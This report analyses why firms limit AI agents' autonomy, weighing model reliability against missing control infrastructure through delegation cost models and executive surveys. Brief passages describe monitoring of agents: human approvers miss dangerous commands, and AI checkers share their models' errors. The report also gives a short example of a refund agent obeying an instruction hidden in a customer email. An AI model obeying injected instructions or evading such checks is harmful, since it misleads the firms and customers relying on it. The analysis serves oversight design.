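# What Keeps Firms from Giving AI Agents Autonomy: Unreliable Models or Missing Controls

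## The two explanations and what would count as real autonomy

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. A firm that adopts one has to decide which actions it may take without a person's approval. A retailer, for example, must decide whether its customer-service agent may issue refunds by itself, and a software company must decide whether an agent may change a live system while customers are using it. Many firms that use agents still want a person to approve steps like these. One explanation is that the underlying models fail too often. Another is that firms lack the systems for permissions, monitoring, approval and recovery that would make the failures tolerable.

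Model developers themselves recommend caution. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises product teams to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can write data or only read it, whether its actions can be reversed, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It recommends human oversight of large refunds, cancelled orders and payments "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This advice is consistent with both explanations, because the firm can lift the oversight once the agent is more reliable, but has to build the ratings, pauses and hand-offs to staff itself.

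### Terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent by its tools. This definition excludes much of what firms call AI. OpenAI likewise excludes simple chatbots and classifiers, because their models do not control the steps of the work.

*Autonomy* is what an agent may do without a person approving it first. A firm decides how much to grant, and can grant the same model a lot or a little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy should be kept separate from capability. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent with only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for the independence an agent shows in practice, which depends on the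 model, the user and the product together. This can differ from what the firm permits, since an agent that may act alone can still stop and ask.

*Reliability* is correct behaviour that holds up over repeated runs and over time. It differs from accuracy, the average success rate on a test. Suppose two refund agents each decide 90% of cases correctly. One always fails on gift-card orders, and the other fails at random. The retailer can send gift-card orders to staff and let the first agent handle the rest, but it can't predict which orders the second agent will get wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits reliability into four properties: consistency across identical runs, robustness to small changes in wording or conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence tracks its success) and a limit on how severe failures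 are.

*Control infrastructure* means the systems around a model that limit, watch, stop or undo its actions. For the refund agent, it might include a cap on the amount it can refund and its own account in the payment system, so that the logs show which refunds it made. An *approval gate* is a point where the agent must wait for a person or an automatic check to let it continue. A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach and damage. It might contain a copy of the order database. Monitoring would flag an unusual run of refunds, and a rollback procedure would reverse them.

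*Verification* is finding out whether an output or action is right. It is separate from control. For example, a $100 cap on refunds limits the loss from a wrong refund even if nobody ever discovers the mistake.

### A ladder of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines to the car industry's levels of automated driving. Four levels are enough to classify most of what firms do with agents.

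| Rung | A refund | A live system |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | The agent recommends; an employee issues the refund | The agent writes a bug report; an engineer makes the fix |
| Acts after approval | The agent prepares the refund and pays it once an employee agrees | The agent prepares the fix and applies it once an engineer agrees |
| Acts within limits | The agent pays refunds up to a set amount and passes on the rest | The agent restarts a failed server but asks before changing code |
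| Completes the process unreviewed | The agent handles the return from complaint to payment | The agent finds the fault, fixes it and releases the fix |

The upper two rungs correspond roughly to the top two levels of the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role. An "approver" hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, and an "observer" can only watch. The lower three levels (operator, collaborator, consultant) differ in who plans the work, which matters less for the refund decision than who releases the money.

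A firm's statement that it uses agents does not show how much autonomy they have. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, yet one of the scales it reproduces reserves the word "agent" for the fully autonomous top level. Usage figures do not show the level of autonomy either. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch on *auto-approve*, which lets it act without asking. The 20-hour average does not distinguish between the two settings.

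An agent can also be on several rungs at once. The retailer's agent may look up orders with no review, pay small refunds within a limit and wait for approval on large ones. Its freedom to look up orders is only a minor form of autonomy, because a mistaken lookup does almost no harm. An agent has real autonomy only when it acts without prior approval and a mistake would harm the firm. Formal rules can understate that autonomy. An employee who clicks "approve" on 300 refunds an hour is going too fast to review them properly, so the agent has in effect moved up a rung. Anthropic also points out that an agent that seems to run alone in a model provider's records may have a human reviewer later in the process.

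### Where agents stand in late 2026

Agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, commonly 50%. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. By November, the figure for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about a work week and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.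 Work inside companies is messier than a test, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times the task length OpenAI finds in its internal work and 41 times the length Google finds. Human approval remains common. Anthropic found signs of a person in the loop in 73% of the tool calls it sampled, which it treats as an upper bound, and 68% of the deployed agents in Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Both figures predate the newest models, and a survey for the consultancy Avanade, reported in November by Pogorelec (2026) in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, suggests that agents have far more freedom.

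### The case that models are too unreliable

Defenders of this explanation can accept that agents finish week-long tasks and still argue that finishing most of them is the wrong standard for unattended work. When a person reviews the output, that person can catch errors, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this arrangement for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. Without a reviewer, each error reaches a customer or a database. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, "yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

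This argument depends mainly on the errors being unpredictable. If the agent could flag the refunds it was likely to get wrong, the retailer could check only those. If it can't, the retailer must check every refund or accept the errors, and checking every refund uses up much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability. On one of their two benchmarks, the models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. If that pattern holds, a careful firm will not grant an agent autonomy because of a longer time horizon alone, and firms use approval gates because models are unreliable and would remove them once reliability improved.

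### The case that controls are missing

Firms already delegate to fallible workers. A retailer lets a new employee issue refunds in the first week, knowing that some will be wrong. It can do this because the employee's login has a spending limit, a supervisor reads a sample of cases, and the accounts department can recover a bad payment. On this view, the retailer holds its AI agent back because it has not yet built equivalent controls. Perhaps the agent shares a login with other software, its decisions leave no usable log, and no one has worked out how to reverse 400 refunds at once.

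The practice of teams that build agents gives the argument some support. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the builders' chief difficulty, and that teams had still been able to deploy agents largely by constraining them. Some agents could only read the systems they worked on, some ran in sandboxes where rule-based checks screened their changes, and some had the same access rights as the employee using them. Anthropic argues that there is already a significant *deployment overhang*, its term for the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they get in practice. If so, a firm could give its agents more autonomy with the model it has today, provided it built the right controls.

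The comparison with employees is imperfect because a clerk who misreads the returns policy makes one mistake at a time and can explain it afterwards, whereas an agent can repeat an error across thousands of accounts before anyone looks. That makes limits and monitoring more urgent, but a firm cannot simply reuse the controls it has for staff. Many of the constraints that Pan and colleagues describe got agents into use by keeping them at low levels of autonomy. This shows that controls make an unreliable model usable, but not that they make it fit to act alone.

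### Obstacles that fit neither explanation

Some firms hold back for reasons that neither better models nor better controls would remove.

- Poor data. If the order records are wrong, a flawless agent will refund the wrong amount.
- Old software. Some systems offer no interface for other programs, so an agent has to click through the screens as a person would.
- Missing skills. Someone has to turn the firm's refund policy into instructions, and someone has to know what to look for when the agent goes astray.
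- Cost. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed called running costs negligible next to the wages of the experts involved, though for some high-volume work the bill for a leading model was prohibitive.
- Unclear value. Only 39% of the teams in the survey compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

Most of these obstacles stop a firm from using agents at all. They explain the gap between use and autonomy only if they are a bigger problem at higher levels of autonomy. Poor data is, because an employee who approves refunds notices that a record is out of date, and an unreviewed agent may not. High running costs usually aren't, since the model costs about the same whether or not a person approves its work, and approval adds wages. Old software can itself be a case of missing controls, for example when a payment system can't give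 the agent narrower rights than a full employee account.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Controls are needed because models err, and an error matters more where nothing contains it. Rabanser and colleagues use a standard formula from risk analysis that makes the dependence plain:

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity when one occurs

Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly pays 2 refunds in 100 and loses $50 on each. The expected loss is $1 per refund. A better model that wrongly pays only 2 in 1,000 reduces this to 10 cents. Keeping the old model but adding a procedure that recovers 90% of the money from wrong refunds has the same effect. If a manager then lets the agent act alone, an outsider who sees only that decision cannot tell whether the better model or the recovery procedure led to it, because both reduce the expected loss by the same amount.

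More reliable models and better controls stop being interchangeable when a few failures cause much larger losses than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes agent failures as mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic, and an average hides the catastrophic ones. A spending cap or a backup limits some of these losses, whatever the model does. But a firm cannot recall a customer's medical record once an agent has sent it to a stranger, so to prevent that loss it depends on access limits set beforehand and, within those limits, on the model's behaviour.

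Overlapping terms also make the two explanations hard to tell apart. Rabanser and colleagues count obedience to set constraints and limited severity as parts of reliability, and the review adds recoverability and governability, which depend heavily on the surrounding system. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists guardrails as one of the three elements of an agent, along with the model and its tools. An executive who complains of unreliable agents may therefore mean that the firm has no rollback procedure, and complaints about weak controls may come from distrust of the model. Stronger evidence comes from cases where only the model or only the controls change, such as when a firm adds limits and logs to the same model or uses a more reliable model under the same controls.

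Verification is best counted separately, because a failure to check an agent's work could fall under either explanation. A firm without a test suite lacks infrastructure, which could count as a missing control. But a model that cannot tell whether its own answer is right is itself at fault, even though better testing tools would make up for it. Some tasks are hard to check under either explanation. Coding agents can compile their programs and run tests, while an insurance agent that Pan and colleagues studied got its feedback only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Anthropic suggests that the same difference could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine and finance, where checking the output may take significant effort, though it leaves open whether those fields will follow software. Ease of checking also affects how models improve. Newsroom America's *METR's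 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that training by trial and reward has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The refund decision presents some of this difficulty too, because neither the agent nor the payment log has a record of whether a vase arrived broken.

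## Economic models of when handing work to an agent pays

Letting an agent act alone saves a firm the cost of a person's work and exposes it to mistakes that the person would have stopped. For a single task, delegation pays when

saving per task > (error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per error) + cost of control

The saving includes the employee's time and the losses from any mistakes the employee would have made. A more reliable model lowers the error rate. The firm has to pay for control infrastructure, which lowers the share of errors that get through or, with caps and rollback, the loss from each error.

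### A worked example

Suppose the retailer has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Each invoice that no employee handles saves $20, and each wrong payment costs $2,000. The retailer can add an automatic check that compares each invoice with its purchase order. The check costs $3 per invoice and stops 75% of wrong payments.

| Agent's error rate | Expected cost without the check | Expected cost with the check | Best choice |
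|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $53 | Keep the employee |
| 2% | $40 | $13 | Delegate with the check |
| 0.5% | $10 | $5.50 | Delegate, preferably with the check |

At a 10% error rate, the check cuts the expected cost by $147, to $53, which is still far more than the $20 saving. A better model with a 2% error rate doesn't make delegation pay by itself either, because the expected cost without the check is $40. The retailer needs both the better model and the check. Reliability and control are therefore complements when models are poor. The check is worth $7 per invoice at a 2% error rate but nothing at 10%, because the retailer would not delegate at 10% even with the check.

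For a retailer whose agent already errs only 2% of the time, either adding the check or moving to a model with a 0.5% error rate is enough to make handing over the work pay. The net gain is $13 per invoice with the check and $10 with the better model. Adding the check to the better model raises the gain by only $4.50 per invoice, and at error rates below 0.2% the check costs more than it saves.

The break-even points show when each explanation for slow delegation would be right. Delegation pays below a 1% error rate without the check and up to 3.4% with it, so a safeguard also leads the firm to accept a worse agent (an instance of risk compensation). If the agent errs between 1% and 3.4% of the time, only the missing control stops the retailer from delegating. Above 3.4%, the model is too unreliable for delegation to pay even with the check. Higher stakes lower both break-even points. If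 a wrong payment cost $20,000, they would fall to 0.1% and 0.34%, so an agent reliable enough for one firm to use without the check could be far too unreliable for another even with it.

An average error rate also hides predictable errors, like those of the refund agent that failed only on gift-card orders. Suppose half the invoices come from regular suppliers and half from new ones, and the invoice agent errs on 0.5% of the first group and 9.5% of the second. The average is 5%. At that rate, delegation costs $28 per invoice even with checking, so the retailer leaves the work to its employee. If the retailer knew that most of the errors were on new suppliers' invoices, it could delegate the regular suppliers' invoices at $5.50 each. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds on this point a theory in which adoption depends on both how good a model is overall and whether users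 can find the areas where it is reliable.

### Delegating part of a process

A firm can also split a process and send only some of its steps to a person. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a cost formula for this, in which a decision by the agent costs less than one passed to a person, but each uncaught mistake by the agent adds a penalty. A step should therefore go to a person when the agent's chance of error multiplied by the penalty exceeds the extra cost of the person. With the invoice figures, that means every step where the agent errs more than 1% of the time. The formula leaves out the cost of people's mistakes, which makes passing steps to a person look better than it is.

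Whether to give a step to an agent also depends on the steps around it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence in which a person must check any AI step that stands alone, but can check a run of consecutive AI steps once, at the end. If three steps are each right 95% of the time, about 86% of runs come out right; at 99%, about 97% do. The firm weighs this loss of accuracy against the time saved by doing two fewer checks. It may give the agent a step that an employee does better, because having the employee do a step in the middle would split the run and add a check.

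This makes progress uneven. Small model improvements may leave the best arrangement unchanged until they pass some threshold, when a much longer run becomes worthwhile and the firm reorganises several steps at once. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this theory in data on how people use Claude. Steps done with AI sit next to each other more often than they would by chance, and a given type of step is more likely to involve AI when its neighbours do. They had to use a language model to work out the order of steps in occupations, but they find the same clustering in business processes that practitioners had put in order. The data record where people use AI but give little indication of whether anyone approved the result, and in the model a person always checks the end of the run. The theory therefore better explains why firms would remove approval gates from the middle of a process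 than why they would remove the last one.

### When employees decide how hard to check

So far the firm has chosen the amount of checking. In an office, an employee often makes that choice, several hundred times a week. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who picks two numbers between 0 and 1: *d*, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort spent checking what comes back. The probability that the task turns out right is

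p(d, s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

Here p_w is the employee's own success rate and p_a is the AI's. φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort *s* catches an AI error. It is zero without effort and rises with diminishing returns. The three terms represent the three ways to succeed: the employee does the task correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI fails and the employee notices and redoes it correctly. The employee weighs the benefit of success and the loss from failure against the effort of working, checking and redoing.

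For any fixed level of checking, both the success rate and the effort change linearly with *d*. The employee's payoff is therefore a straight line in *d*, so it is highest when the employee delegates everything or nothing. After delegating, the employee checks the AI's work only if the first bit of checking catches enough errors to justify the effort. The three possible patterns are therefore manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation. If a small improvement in the AI turns the slope from negative to positive, the employee switches from doing all the work manually to delegating all of it.

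The jump in delegation depends on the model being linear in *d*. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of *d*, some employees delegate part of the work and the transition becomes smoother. It would be smoother still in a large firm, because tasks there would cross their thresholds at different times.

A better model can reduce checking because the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's failure rate, 1 − p_a. With the illustrative values in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, an employee of middling skill checks hard enough to catch about 40% of the AI's errors when it is right 65% of the time. When the AI is right 80% of the time, the employee catches about 21%, and from 87.5% upwards the employee stops checking altogether. The work still improves in this example, from about 76% correct to 83% and then 87.5%.

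A more accurate AI can lower the success rate when an employee works quickly but cannot spot the AI's mistakes. Suppose the employee is right 75% of the time. When the AI is right 65% of the time, the employee does the task by hand. When the AI improves to 70%, handing over the task unchecked saves the employee enough effort to be worth the extra failures, so the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This leaves the employee better off but the employer worse off, because the employer has more at stake in the result.

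Huang and colleagues also apply their formulas to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases. With AI, that fell to 39.5%, a difference of two cases, and the time per case fell by about a third. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to estimate the model, not as a test of it. In the model, an employer that can observe checking can pay employees to do it, which moves some of them from unchecked to checked delegation.

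### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the cost of checking the main limit on the whole economy. Their argument rests on two cost curves. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it keeps falling as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

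cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that an investment was bad, and someone is responsible for it in the meantime. More computing power does not shorten that wait. Automation may even make checking harder, because people gain the experience needed to check work by doing the routine tasks that agents take over.

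A firm automates a task if automation costs less than the wage, and verifies the result if verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on it. These two comparisons divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: code with a good test suite | Runaway risk zone: long-range business plans |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: building trust with a difficult client |

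As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, and those in the right-hand column enter the runaway risk zone. A careful firm might refuse to use an agent there, but Catalini and colleagues argue that many firms will deploy one because they bear only part of the harm.

The invoice example shows how that can be rational. Suppose $1,900 of each $2,000 loss from the agent with a 2% error rate falls on suppliers and customers. The firm's expected cost is then $2 per invoice without the check and $3.50 with it, so it delegates without the check and gains $18 per invoice. Across all parties, however, this creates $40 in expected losses per invoice to save $20. If the law made the firm pay for the full loss, it would buy the check. Costly verification therefore makes a firm that bears its own losses less willing to give an agent autonomy, but it can lead a firm that passes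 most losses to others to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Does checking have to take human time?

The conclusion that verification will fall ever further behind depends on people doing the verifying. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes this partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as passing a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary work that machines can do rather than as verification. It is unclear how much of the checking a firm needs is not yet measurable and so, by their definition, takes human time.

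In mathematics and some software, people need to check very little of an agent's work. Columbia DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes a computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of code. Nobody has to read those lines, because a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the same method to spread to everyday software, since the checker rejects any invalid proof a model writes. Someone must still specify what the program should do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats this as separate human work that automatic checking cannot remove, because being able to check an answer does not tell people what to ask for. In its model, easy checking reduces the human effort that unfamiliar work requires, but that effort still grows in proportion to the size of the job.

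Machines can take over some informal checking too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, partway through a coding session, received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the same rates applied to the invoice agent with 2% errors, human approval would leave an expected loss of about $35 per invoice before wages, and the automatic check would leave $4.40. Anthropic sells the product, and its testers were not guarding their own code, so the comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, the result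 is hard to reconcile with a model in which safety rises with the hours people spend approving.

People also do poorly at longer reviews. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave participants a detailed record of the steps an agent had taken on a computer, and the participants missed small errors with large effects.

The best argument for keeping people involved is that AI checkers tend to make the same mistakes as the models they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide, more often when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it produced that answer itself. Using a different kind of checker may not help much. *Decision Models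 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found correlated errors there too.

Correlation between checks matters most when the model is poor. At a 10% error rate, one $3 check left the retailer with an expected cost of $53. If the retailer adds a second check with the same price and miss rate, and the two fail independently, only 6.25% of errors get past both. The expected cost falls to $18.50, and delegation pays. But if the second check misses everything the first one missed, the expected cost rises to $56, because the retailer spends another $3 and catches no more errors. Whether controls alone can make up for an unreliable model therefore depends on how different the checks are from one another.

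Removing a person from each action also moves some of the work elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that people must set the limits of the agent's authority beforehand, then validate the result and repair any damage afterwards. A firm should count those hours as part of the cost of control. But they need not grow with every action the agent takes (one set of payment rules can cover a million invoices), and this is where Catalini and colleagues' assumption looks weakest.

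### Why a firm might keep people in charge of a better machine

A firm may have good reason to leave a decision with an employee even when a machine would decide better. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show how this can happen when the employee can learn things the machine does not know, but only with effort. If the machine has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when the machine finds nothing, so the employee puts in less effort, which they compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

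In a numerical example of the trade-off in their model, the machine identifies the firm's best option 60% of the time, and an employee working without it would find a good option 50% of the time. The firm gets 90% as much value from the employee's favourite option as from its own best option, while the employee gets half as much value from the firm's best option as from their own favourite.

- If the machine decides, the employee's success rate drops to 20%, and the firm gets 67% of the highest possible payoff.
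- If the employee decides and falls back on the machine's advice when stuck, the employee succeeds 35% of the time, and the firm gets about 71%.

The firm does better by leaving the employee in charge, even though the machine is more reliable. In this case, it should hand over the decision only once the machine succeeds about 87.5% of the time. Athey and colleagues also show that a firm may prefer a less reliable machine than it could have, or even one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because either keeps the employee working.

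The model predates today's agents and applies only where the employee's effort adds something. It is a good description of a hiring manager who meets the candidates, but a poor one of a clerk who approves routine refunds. Where it applies, the firm would keep a person in charge even if both AI models and controls improved.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

A factor binds when improving it would change the firm's decision. If reliability binds, the agent makes too many errors for any control the firm could reasonably buy, and only a better model helps. Firms that use the same model get the new version at about the same time, so they should extend autonomy at about the same time. If controls bind, the model is already good enough for firms that can contain its mistakes. Firms with the same model should then grant different amounts of autonomy depending on their permissions,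 logs and rollback, and a firm that buys these tools should grant more autonomy without changing its model. If verification binds, autonomy should vary more between tasks than between firms. A retailer might let an agent fix code that its tests cover but not let it judge whether a vase arrived broken.

Comparisons between firms need to account for losses per error, which can vary widely even among firms using the same model. A bank and a clothing shop might therefore grant agents different amounts of autonomy even if reliability were the only constraint. Timing can also mislead, because developers often release new models and new control tools close together. Where models and controls are complements, a new model may have no effect until the firm also adds controls, so a delay after a release does not by itself rule out the reliability explanation.

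| What binds | When autonomy increases | Firms using the same model | Differences between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | In jumps, soon after better models come out | Grant similar autonomy for similar work | Most autonomy where the model makes the fewest serious errors |
| Controls | Some time after models become capable, in jumps when control tools arrive | Grant different autonomy, depending on their tools | Most autonomy where the firm can limit or reverse an action |
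| Verification | When a test or other cheap check becomes available for the task | Grant similar autonomy where they have the same means of checking | Most autonomy where a person or program can easily tell whether the result is right |

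## Surveys of executives, and what their sponsors sell

Executives decide how much autonomy an agent gets, so the most direct way to choose between the explanations is to ask executives what holds them back. The many surveys that did so in 2025 and 2026 produced different answers, and many of the companies that paid for them sell a product meant to remove one of the obstacles.

### What executives name as obstacles

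Two large surveys put the reliability of models at or near the top of the list of obstacles. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, commissioned a survey of 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries for its 2026 report. According to Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* (2026), the problems they named in scaling agents included a skills gap and limited organisational readiness (69%), the reliability and unpredictability of language models (68%), data infrastructure and quality (66%), and governance, risk and compliance (65%). Even with this many respondents, the one-point gap between first and second place could easily be chance.

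ChapsVision, which sells data and agent software, surveyed 740 executives at companies with at least 5,000 employees in March 2026. Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) presents the results. According to its text, 43% cite reliability and hallucinations as a barrier, 42% cite security and privacy, and 40% cite accuracy. Its bar chart of barriers shows 78%, 66% and 51%, but those numbers match, bar for bar, a separate chart of the departments that use agents, so the barriers chart is almost certainly a production error.

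Other surveys put security first. Lichtenberg (2025) reported for Fortune on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, run by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services and sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells an automation platform. Cybersecurity and privacy led the list of challenges at 31%, followed by the quality of data output at 23%, and unready business processes and limited infrastructure at 22% each. Docker, which sells software for running programs in isolated containers, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision-makers, and 40% named security as their top blocker when building agents. In a survey of 500 US decision-makers for the professional services firm EY, nearly nine in ten saw roadblocks to adopting agents. CIO Dive lists the main ones as cybersecurity, data privacy, a lack of regulation and gaps in company policy.

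The research firm Forrester most clearly supports the view that controls are missing. Its report *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) argues that the technology has arrived but companies are not yet ready for it, and that risk management is the real constraint. The report also describes money as an obstacle, because most companies can justify putting agents into production only for narrow efficiency gains. Logging every autonomous action well enough to satisfy an auditor adds to the cost.

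Deloitte's *From Ambition to Activation* (2026) provides less evidence. It draws on more than 3,000 leaders, from directors to chief executives, who work directly on their companies' AI projects. Deloitte writes that agentic AI is raising new governance and control challenges, but such challenges do not necessarily stop firms from delegating.

These surveys also cover obstacles to different goals. Confluent's respondents described problems in scaling agents, and Docker's described problems in building them. In Avanade's survey of 3,600 decision-makers, which the research company Vanson Bourne ran, 36% put security, governance or regulation among the biggest barriers to their company becoming an "AI leader". An executive could answer all of these questions without explaining why an employee still has to approve an agent's decisions, such as refunds.

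### How the wording shapes the ranking

Letting people tick every obstacle in a survey can produce a different ranking from having them choose only the main one. Suppose ten executives all worry about security, but seven of them limit their agents' autonomy mainly because the models make mistakes. Security ranks first, by ten votes to seven, if they can tick every obstacle that applies, but reliability ranks first, by seven to three, if each must choose one.

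Confluent's four leading answers add up to 268%, so its respondents must have chosen several each. The 68% for reliability shows that most of these IT leaders consider it a problem, but it leaves open how many would delegate more if models improved. By contrast, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report on a European Central Bank survey of about 6,000 firms whose answers add up to 101%, which suggests that each firm gave one main reason. Firms that used AI moderately, rarely or not at all named these obstacles in December 2025:

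- lack of AI skills, 25%
- concerns about data, privacy and ethics, 19%
- incompatibility with existing systems, 19%
- AI not useful to the firm, 16%
- distrust of AI's results, 13%
- costs greater than benefits, 9%

Distrust of results is the closest of these to the reliability explanation, and it ranks second to last. The share of firms citing it rises to 23% in information technology and research, where only 11% consider AI not useful. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this to those firms' greater experience with AI. If they are right, doubts about reliability become more important once a firm has found a use for AI. But ethical and data concerns are also highest in these firms, at 26%, so the pattern does not clearly support either explanation.

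The ranking of obstacles can reverse again when a survey asks how serious each one is. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers 3,500 businesses interviewed by telephone between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked which factors had prevented the firm from adopting AI, then how significant each one was. Multiplying the percentage of firms that named an obstacle by the percentage of those firms that considered it significant gives the share of all firms that did both.

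| Obstacle | Firms naming it | Of those, share calling it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

DSIT ranks ethical concerns as the "most significant" barrier when it counts only the firms that have them, but it also reports that they hold back fewer than half as many firms as a lack of identified uses does. A company could cite either ranking in a press release.

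Calling something a concern is weaker evidence than calling it a barrier. Forrester supports its claim about risk management with a survey in which 49% of security decision-makers named agentic AI as a concern, but someone whose job is security may be concerned about a system and still approve it. Agreement with a survey's statement is even weaker evidence. More than 60% of the leaders in EY's survey agreed that employees' fear of replacement would stifle the adoption of agents, but this doesn't show that it had done so at their own firms.

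Small additions to a survey answer can also shift the result by several points. Martin (2026), in *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*, compares two announcements about an Arlington Research study of executives. Both came from Denodo, which sells software that gives AI systems access to a company's data. In September, Denodo said that 56% of the executives considered finding trustworthy and relevant data a significant barrier. In April, its figure was 63% for a broader answer that included preparing the data for use.

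Some answers mix the two explanations. In Docker's survey, 45% said the biggest challenge was ensuring tools were "secure, trusted, and enterprise-ready". An executive might choose this because the tools lack access limits, or because the model might misuse them. Even "security" alone is ambiguous. If someone hides an instruction in a customer's email and the refund agent obeys it, the model failed to recognise an attack and the payment system failed to limit what the agent could pay.

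The broadest category is "trust", which ChapsVision uses to cover reliability, security and accuracy. It reports that 86% of executives cite at least one of the three. Since 42% cited security, at least 44% must have cited reliability, accuracy or both. Complaints about what the models produce were therefore at least as common as complaints about security, but the combined figure obscures this.

### Sponsors and their products

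Several more vendors have published surveys about agents. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) presents a survey of 260 engineers and leaders for Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software. In DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026), 94% of organisations report operational problems after deploying agents. The 413 respondents work in highly regulated industries, and DataRobot sells a platform for building and running agents. *'The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report from Boomi, which sells software for connecting data and applications. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) is a study for AvePoint, which sells tools for governing data and AI.

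| Sponsor | What it sells | Obstacle it stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Confluent | Data streaming | Poor data infrastructure |
| Denodo | A layer for accessing data | Data that firms cannot find or trust |
| Boomi | Data and application integration | Poor data behind the lack of trust |
| ChapsVision | Data and agent software | Lack of trust, and poor access to company knowledge |
| DataRobot | An agent platform | Governance, running costs and on-premises needs |
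| Monte Carlo | Monitoring | Inability to see what agents do |
| Docker | Containers and tool security | Insecure tools |
| Workato and Amazon Web Services | Automation and cloud computing | Unready infrastructure and disconnected systems |
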